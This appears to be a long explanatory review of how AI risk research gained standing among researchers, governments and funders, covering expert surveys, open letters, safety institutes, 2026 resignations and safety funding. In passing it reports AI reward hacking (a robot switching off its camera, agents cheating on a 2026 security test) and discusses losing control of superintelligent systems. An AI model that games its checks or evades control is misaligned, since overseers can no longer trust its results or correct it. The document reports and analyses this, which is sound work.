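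Price advises people to listen to those closest to the evidence, but the surveys differ on how closeness affects people's views. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than people one step away. In their survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. That group included researchers at any company, whereas Field and colleagues interviewed people from the few companies that build the most advanced models. Those people have seen unreleased systems that nobody else has, but they also have the most money at stake.

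### Catastrophe within five years

A larger study found much higher probabilities for a much broader kind of disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, environmental harm and weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations made no extra effort to reduce the risks. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design.

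Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the study's figure of 21.5 per cent as odds of one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But the study also counted severe damage to things like democracy and privacy as a catastrophe, as well as any financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening human survival. The 21.5 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that millions will die, let alone of extinction.

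Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments. In one tournament, an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, and the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The highest estimate is about a sixtieth of 21.5 per cent. The participants also differed. The Delphi experts rated severity only for risks in their own specialties, and they may have chosen those specialties because the risks worried them.

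All the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. As in the London survey, no single risk dominated, and each was chosen by fewer than 27 per cent of the experts. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power.

### Support for slowing down

All of these researchers answered before news of the break-ins emerged in July 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems).

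The closest earlier figure comes from the 2023 survey, which asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. The two surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 35 per cent to more than half may not mean that opinion changed that much in three years. A researcher could want a few companies to slow down while hoping that the rest of the field speeds up. The new figure also combines people who want a modest delay with people who want a complete halt, who would support very different laws. Asking a similar sample the 2023 question again would show how far opinion has moved.

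## How the subject's standing among scientists and governments changed

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of leading members to give their views on runaway machines. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, seven years before Oren Etzioni polled the association's fellows. Molecular biologists had gathered at Asilomar in 1975, during a moratorium on gene-splicing experiments, to discuss how to make the work safe. The AI panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, liked the symbolism of the location but saw no comparable emergency in AI.

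### The panel of 2009

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that one subgroup had examined popular fears about AI, which science fiction had spread for decades. The panelists were skeptical of Irving John Good's idea of runaway improvement, known as an "intelligence explosion", and of any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to nearer-term problems.

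The panelists also wanted more research into ways of verifying how complex systems behave. Some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, since technical work would help show how likely one was. These recommendations conflicted somewhat with the panel's proposal to tell the public that the likelihood was low, because nobody had yet done the work that would help to estimate it. But experts often have good reason to think something unlikely without a special study, and the slow pace of AI was such a reason. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

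The panel did take some speculative risks seriously. Another subgroup considered computer viruses that could learn and reason. It knew of no criminal who had built one, but recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Such viruses would have been a much smaller step from the technology of 2009 than a machine that redesigns itself.

Around five years later, Selman gave a talk on why opinion had shifted. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written programs that could plan, search and reason, assuming that some other system would supply a description of the program's surroundings, but no such system existed. Even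 Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once neural networks could recognize images and speech, engineers could apply the older methods to the real world.

Selman also admitted that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before the networks began to work. That is a reason to distrust the panel's confidence, but it doesn't support the warning. Better perception suggested that very capable machines might arrive sooner, but it was little evidence of whether people could control them. Selman saw no consensus among researchers on what to do.

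### Borrowed prestige

In the spring of 2012 Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn began planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Price told Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. Price writes that the founders wanted the centre to be a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to make neglected risks more respectable as subjects of study, which would help determine which risks needed attention and which could safely be ignored.

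Cambridge's prestige would help a false warning get a hearing as much as a true one, so the plan depended on sorting the true warnings from the false ones afterwards.

The effect was also gradual. In 2017, five years after the first conversations, the centre held a workshop on risk and the culture of science. It still counted AI risk researchers among the mavericks it invited, along with people working on nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The organizers asked whether they could "engineer a Maverick Room", where useful unconventional thinkers would be safe from science's "immune system".

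The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, tried to win over AI researchers. In January 2015 it brought researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who had been warning about AI risk. An open letter published that month called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, as did Yann LeCun, who has since become one of the best-known critics of such warnings. LeCun could sign because the letter did not mention extinction. The letter is therefore good evidence that leading researchers now considered safety research respectable, but weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

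The letter came with a list of research priorities, which ranged from employment and law to keeping control of very capable machines. On control, the list quoted the 2009 panel's skepticism and its remark that more research would be valuable. These sentences had reassured the public in 2009 and were now used to support a research program. The first grants followed within months.

### A robot that cleans offices

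The next step made the subject look more like ordinary engineering. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, most of them at Google or OpenAI, described five ways in which a machine might cause an accident because its designers had made a mistake. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
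- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- **Oversight:** its owner has no time to check every decision, so the robot must learn from occasional feedback whether an object is rubbish or somebody's phone.
- **Exploration:** it experiments with new ways of mopping, and tries a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar surroundings:** habits that were safe in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

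None of these requires a superintelligence. Amodei and his co-authors argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make discussion speculative and imprecise. A doctoral student could now build a simulated robot, measure how often it cheated, and publish the result at a conference without taking a view on human extinction.

The five problems are still related to the larger warning about an AI takeover. The robot that switches off its camera makes the same kind of mistake as Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, and the OpenAI agents that cheated on their security test in 2026 were reward hacking on a much larger scale. But someone can study reward hacking for a whole career and still think a takeover is impossible, so the success of this research did not require anyone to accept the warning.

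### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, described the older attitude in an April 2023 magazine column, *Facing AI extinction*. He had known the arguments before the advances of 2012 but had assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so most researchers had narrowed their ambitions and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, he wrote, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction. The column opened with the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, who could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill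 everyone.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in AI, changed their public position that spring. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton said in May that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In July Bengio told the US Senate that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. LeCun did not change his mind, although he had the same expertise and had seen the same chatbots.

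Krueger then suggested that researchers sign a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023 as its statement on extinction. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, fourteen years after they had chaired the panel that wanted to reassure the public. The statement gave no probability, so they may still have thought extinction unlikely, but they now wanted governments to treat it as a priority. When reporters asked about the statement, Jean-Pierre replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking "very carefully" at the matter.

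### What researchers say it cost them

The Center for AI Safety said that people still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks, and that it hoped the statement would help. Some first-hand testimony supports this. The researchers whom Price's centre called mavericks, some of whom worked on AI risk, felt that their subjects had damaged their reputations. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues in 2025 that academics risk being taken for crackpots. These accounts describe lost respect, not dismissals or refused promotions, so they are better evidence that researchers kept quiet than that anyone lost a post.

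In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about the dangers of AI. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote, and several signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Kokotajlo's account is stronger evidence that people are threatened for speaking about AI risk than reports of embarrassment are, but a company might punish any damaging criticism, even on a respectable subject.

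People who study the present harms of AI have faced this too. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the present dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Hinton left Google on good terms in 2023 and won a Nobel prize the following year. People who are already famous can apparently warn about extinction with less risk to their careers.

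### The institutes and their changing names

In November 2023, governments gave official standing to a subject that researchers had dismissed as science fiction. At the UK's AI Safety Summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test these models, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others later set up their own. In 2024 the US institute made Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, its head of AI safety.

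Government attitudes to AI safety shifted after President Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and revoked his predecessor's order on AI. That February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

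The new names did not accurately reflect what the institutes did. British ministers said theirs would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. This put potential catastrophes ahead of some present harms, the reverse of what critics of existential risk had asked for. The American center also continued to test models for dangerous abilities. Removing the word "safety" mattered mainly because it showed researchers and companies which concerns the government would welcome.

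The American center then became less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months in the job and gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By November the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence what such a center finds, its tests are weaker evidence of whether a danger is real.

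### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the whole field deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

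The signatories included Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* signed. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a possibility that the 2009 panel had doubted.

The public statements differ more than the word "warning" suggests:

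| Date | Danger named | Request |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Unspecified "pitfalls" | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| March 2023 | Several, including loss of control of civilization | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| May 2023 | Human extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| July 2026 | AI progress that outruns understanding and control | Tools that would make a slowdown possible |

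A researcher might sign one of these statements and reject another, so a rising number of signatures does not show that more researchers believe any single claim. Only some of the companies' employees signed in 2026, and signing carries little risk once the chief executive has signed. That low risk is still a change from 2024, when several employees who asked for the right to warn about AI risks hid their names.

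### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in posts that drew more than 100 million views within days. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He insisted that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

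His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies alignment, endorsed the post and added that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term".

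Many people called Hubinger's post either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his shares when he left. Axios suggests that much of the shock came from a difference in language. Researchers in a laboratory can use "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but nobody would board an aircraft with those odds. The public therefore learned a good deal from the posts about what some insiders believe, but very little new about the machines.

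Reaction in Congress was divided. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. One proposal would require a "kill switch" in every AI system. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. An anonymous senior Democrat on one committee thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". This is unusually direct evidence that an alarming claim can make a legislator trust the speaker less. However, the same Democrat still took the subject seriously enough to support a special committee on AI.

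The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators from both parties, including Ted Cruz, back a bill that would let regulators block models posing catastrophic risks. Solender's survey of the proposals, published a day earlier, does not mention it, so the claim needs confirmation.

### From "hoax" to safety audits

President Trump's response was harsher. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he accepted that AI needed some regulation, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever asked for regulation that would bankrupt them. Amodei had just published an essay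 calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. Trump took this as a sign of conspiracy, though it could also be a sign that the executives meant what they said.

Trump also told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", which denies the film plot but does not address the argument about control. Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster* how Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks's accusation is a political version of the claim that donors created the concern, which Gebru makes from the opposite side of politics.

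Republican lawmakers did not all follow Trump. More than a dozen said they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026), while others dismissed the warnings as a money grab (Raw Story, *'I'm not buying it'*, 2026).

Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced a voluntary agreement on AI controls that included audits and cybersecurity measures (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. Critics had mocked the new term as science fiction, but the government adopted it without anyone having to accept the warning about superintelligent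 machines. The official term now covers ordinary software as well as those hypothetical machines.

Disagreement remained after the new policy, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a task force that has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. In December the task force and six companies set the first deadlines under their non-binding agreement, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for controlling the models and reviews by company boards are due in January. By the end of 2026 the US government was asking for safety checks, although the president rejected the most alarming reason for them.

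### Why the standing changed

The Cambridge founders were counting on prestige to improve the subject's standing. It probably worked best on governments, because ministers can't easily judge the technical arguments and have to rely on who makes them. But Turing, Wiener and Good had great prestige in the 1950s and 1960s, and no research field grew out of their warnings. Prestige also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, since few people in AI had more of it.

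Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors give a more critical version of this explanation in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that a close-knit community, drawn from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, built much of the field's credibility itself. Its members recruited newcomers, produced forecasts that put numbers on their fears, and offered prizes for research on the questions they considered important. Members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they could present the community's conclusions as expert opinion. This helps explain how the ideas reached governments so quickly. It explains Horvitz and Selman less well, because they had established careers and had publicly doubted the warning before the community became influential.

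Restating the warning as technical problems made the research publishable, but people who respected the research did not necessarily take the warning seriously. The 2009 panel had already welcomed research on verifying the behavior of complex systems while doubting that people would lose control of them. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found a similar separation between the research and the warning when they reviewed several hundred papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). Much of the work addresses practical problems in current systems, such as making a model resist deliberate attempts to fool it, and continues a long tradition of safety engineering.

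Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a broader definition of AI safety that is not tied to existential risk. They argue that the narrow definition puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who reject the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Some US officials' reactions since 2025 fit that last concern. But under a broader definition, a university or government could claim to have a large program of AI safety research even if none of it dealt with machines that resist correction.

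Of the three explanations, progress in AI best fits the timing. Researchers' opinions shifted after machines learned to recognize images and speech, after ChatGPT, and as AI began to automate AI research. Selman, Hinton and Bengio all said progress changed their minds. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but these three had little reason to invent an explanation that made their earlier forecasts look wrong. The other two explanations also depend partly on progress, because once the machines worked, famous researchers had more reason to endorse the warning and engineers had more to experiment on.

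LeCun shows that progress doesn't settle whether machines would escape control. The security tests of 2026 provide more direct evidence on that question. The US government also became more hostile to talk of safety in 2025, even though AI was improving rapidly. The advances that alarmed researchers also lifted the stock market and gave politicians a race with China to win. Comparing specialties would help to separate the explanations. If progress was the main cause, opinion should have changed earlier among people who work on language models than among those in robotics, where machines improved more slowly, even though both groups read the same open letters.

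## Whether ridicule kept research money away

A poor reputation could have reduced funding for AI safety research in four ways:

- Researchers avoided the subject and never applied for money.
- Applicants disguised it as something more respectable, which hid the demand for it.
- Reviewers gave proposals about it lower marks.
- Funding agencies created no program for it, so researchers had nowhere obvious to apply.

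Any effect of ridicule on funding is hard to observe because funders usually keep reviewers' comments confidential, and nobody can count the proposals that researchers never wrote. The best evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how reviewers treat unusual ideas, and from figures on who paid for AI safety research and how many people applied.

### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

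Competition for grants is so intense that even a slight prejudice could matter. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the US National Institutes of Health funded fewer than one application in six and the National Science Foundation about one in four. Applicants gave up between a third and a half of the rejected projects. Reviewers also disagree so much that luck plays a large part, so a single rejection is poor evidence of ridicule.

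Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment at an American medical school, which had invited ideas for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150 proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical scientists, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know one another's names. To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

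The estimated score of the most novel proposals was about 2.7 points lower than that of the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, however, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

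The researchers could randomly assign reviewers to proposals, but could not randomize how novel the proposals were. Their estimate therefore depends on statistical controls, such as the applicant's publication record, which they had for only 689 of the scores. They also could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) links novelty in grants to greater later impact, which suggests that the penalty is a mistake, but it covers only funded grants. If reviewers demand more of novel proposals, the few that win funding will be unusually good, even if most are not.

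The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise because reviewers were assigned at random. They scored proposals close to their own field about one point lower than proposals far from it. An AI researcher who scores a proposal on controlling AI low may therefore be noticing faults, as experts do with any work they know well.

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how reviewers respond to one another's scores. In two medical grant competitions, 369 reviewers assessed 97 proposals, for a total of 761 reviewer-proposal pairs. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a range of invented scores attributed to other experts, and could then change their own. The maximum score was 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.

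Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. This suggests that criticism counted for more than praise, but the two groups were not fully comparable, because a reviewer who had already given top marks could not see a higher score. Among reviewers who had given middling scores, and could have seen either kind, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, a gap well within the margin of error. Comparing middling scores given by the same reviewer produced a larger gap again, but with wide margins of error. The experiment clearly shows that reviewers move toward one another's scores, but the evidence that they move further down than up is weaker.

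Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, explain that agencies also typically rank proposals by their average score, which works against novel ideas because reviewers rarely agree about them. Suppose four reviewers give a proposal on AI risk 8 out of 9, and a fifth, who thinks it is science fiction, gives it 2. Its average is 6.8, so it ranks below a conventional proposal that everyone gave 7. If the first four then saw the low score and each lowered their own by 0.75, the average would fall to 6.2.

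Neither experiment tested proposals about AI risk or the effect of ridicule. A new combination of medical keywords isn't embarrassing to fund, so reviewers could have penalized a proposal about machines escaping control much more heavily. That penalty could also have had a cause other than ridicule. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) cites Australian data in which proposals that crossed disciplines won funding less often. Early work on AI risk combined computer science with philosophy and economics, so it might have lost funding for that reason even if every reviewer had respected it.

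### The grants of 2015

Before 2015, AI safety research depended on a few small institutes and private donors such as Jaan Tallinn. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists about ten full-time technical researchers each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. If each researcher cost $150,000 a year, the two would together have needed about $3 million a year.

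In January 2015, just after the meeting in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for grants on safe and beneficial AI. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical research (CSER 2015). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, called these the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject.

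Nearly 300 teams applied for about $6 million from the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy judged that the institute would have to turn away good proposals, so it added $1.186 million. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced 37 winning teams and a planned total of $7 million. Some projects dealt with superintelligence or with teaching machines what people value, while others concerned autonomous weapons or the economic effects of AI, so the total covers much more than existential risk.

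The 300 applications count against the idea that researchers were too embarrassed to work on the subject in 2015. About one team in eight won a grant, which made the competition harder than most. But new funding also attracts researchers who adapt existing projects, so not all of the teams had necessarily been waiting years for the chance. Open Philanthropy thought the proposals were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of its reviewers had implied.

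Some teams from leading institutions with strong proposals also dropped out between the two rounds of the competition. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants put them off. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants complained that so little money hardly justified such a long application. Embarrassment might also explain the withdrawals, but nobody asked the teams why they left.

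Journalists still treated the subject as slightly absurd. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said the money would stop AI from "going down Skynet's path", a reference to *The Terminator*. Fortune (2015) called the grants another of Musk's "far-out projects". Both articles appeared after the winners had been chosen, so they cannot have put off that year's applicants, though they may have discouraged other academics from applying later.

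### Public programs

Eight years later, the NSF opened a dedicated program, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The agency published the call in February 2023, a month before the open letter that asked for a pause in AI development, so the public alarm of that spring cannot explain the program. Planning may well have begun before ChatGPT appeared.

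The call for proposals describes the problem in engineering terms. It covers systems that withstand extreme events and ways to inspect a model's internal workings. Extinction is not listed as a concern, but the listed failures include systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the warning's claim about goals. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the program and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

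Applicants could therefore study part of the warning without mentioning it, but most of them weren't disguising their work. NSF's first awards gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Several dealt with power systems, driverless cars or robots, which need to be safe whatever happens with superintelligence. Researchers on one Harvard project did promise to study the safety of generative AI in both the "near and long term". The list of awards can't show how many applicants privately worried about losing control of AI, and some winners may never have thought about it.

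The safety program was also small. The NSF spent over $800 million on AI-related activities in the 2023 financial year, according to GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The $10 million a year planned for the program is little more than 1 per cent of that, although other NSF grants may also have supported safety research.

Britain went further and used the word "alignment" openly. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. The White House's call came five months after Vice-President JD Vance had derided "hand-wringing about safety". Officials who disliked talk of AI safety could evidently still accept research on controlling AI.

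The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the fund had grown to £27 million (more than $36.3 million, according to GovConExec), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. In one, economists from Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control advanced AI.

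The project had 13 applicants for every grant, so demand far exceeded its funding. The institute had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a later notice, says that a similar program is unlikely that year, although other academic grants should follow. The notice gives no reason. Public funding for a subject can shrink because of budgets or changed priorities, so a gap in funding is weak evidence of contempt for the subject.

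### Private money in 2026

By then private donors were spending far more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

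The programs cover different kinds of work, so their totals are only roughly comparable:

| Source of money | Period | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015, over three years | about $7 million | 37 projects, including economics and autonomous weapons |
| NSF with private partners | 2023–24 | $20 million planned | Safety of systems that learn, including driverless cars |
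| UK Alignment Project | 2025–26 | £27 million | 60 projects on alignment |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | over $1 billion expected | The same |

One of Coefficient's grants gives $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. That is more than four times the whole British fund. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK institute when the Alignment Project began. DIGIT quoted him then calling alignment one of the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

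Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose estimated giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for the funders with a 2025 figure. Both sums are rough because many of the entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives it to another. The 2026 sum includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of the safety grants it had described in June. Coefficient alone accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so the worry about a few like-minded donors remains.

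Coefficient also makes decisions differently from a review panel, where one skeptical reviewer can sink a proposal by lowering its average score. A typical Coefficient grant needs the approval of the staff member who investigated it and one other person. The organization approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. This approval process protects unusual ideas from ridicule, but it also removes a chance for somebody to notice that an idea is bad.

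Coefficient attributes the increase to rapid progress in AI, the possibility that powerful systems will arrive within a few years, and the chance that new donors will soon appear, which means the field should grow in time to use their money well. It doesn't mention respectability. The field's poor reputation didn't stop Coefficient from funding it in 2015, nor did it stop whoever first paid for GovAI, a research group on AI policy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the group's founding premise, ten years earlier, as "speculative at the time". If ridicule kept money away, it probably affected universities and public agencies more than donors who already believed the warning.

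### Safety's share of research and spending

Publication counts show that the subject has spread beyond these donors. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The count includes work on misaligned or dangerous advanced systems and leaves out most research on fairness and factual errors. The boundary between these categories is vague, and the model sorted papers using only their titles and abstracts.

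*Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier and broader count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found a lower share. It counted about 45,000 safety-related articles published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. The count tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety, although ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that a paper on making AI more accurate in general probably wouldn't qualify. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that the observatory's parent center has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. That funding is a reason to check the method, but a donor who wants the field to look established would not obviously welcome such a low share.

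The average safety article in ETO's data had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Researchers would be unlikely to cite safety work this often if they thought the whole subject ridiculous. But ETO's definition of safety is so broad that the average is weak evidence of how researchers treat papers on takeover or extinction, and a few famous papers can raise an average.

Most of the growth in safety papers at the conferences came from outside the organizations and donors usually associated with AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known connection to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available did, or about 16 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some connections. Even so, donors do not seem to have paid directly for most of the new work, though they may have helped to make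 it fashionable.

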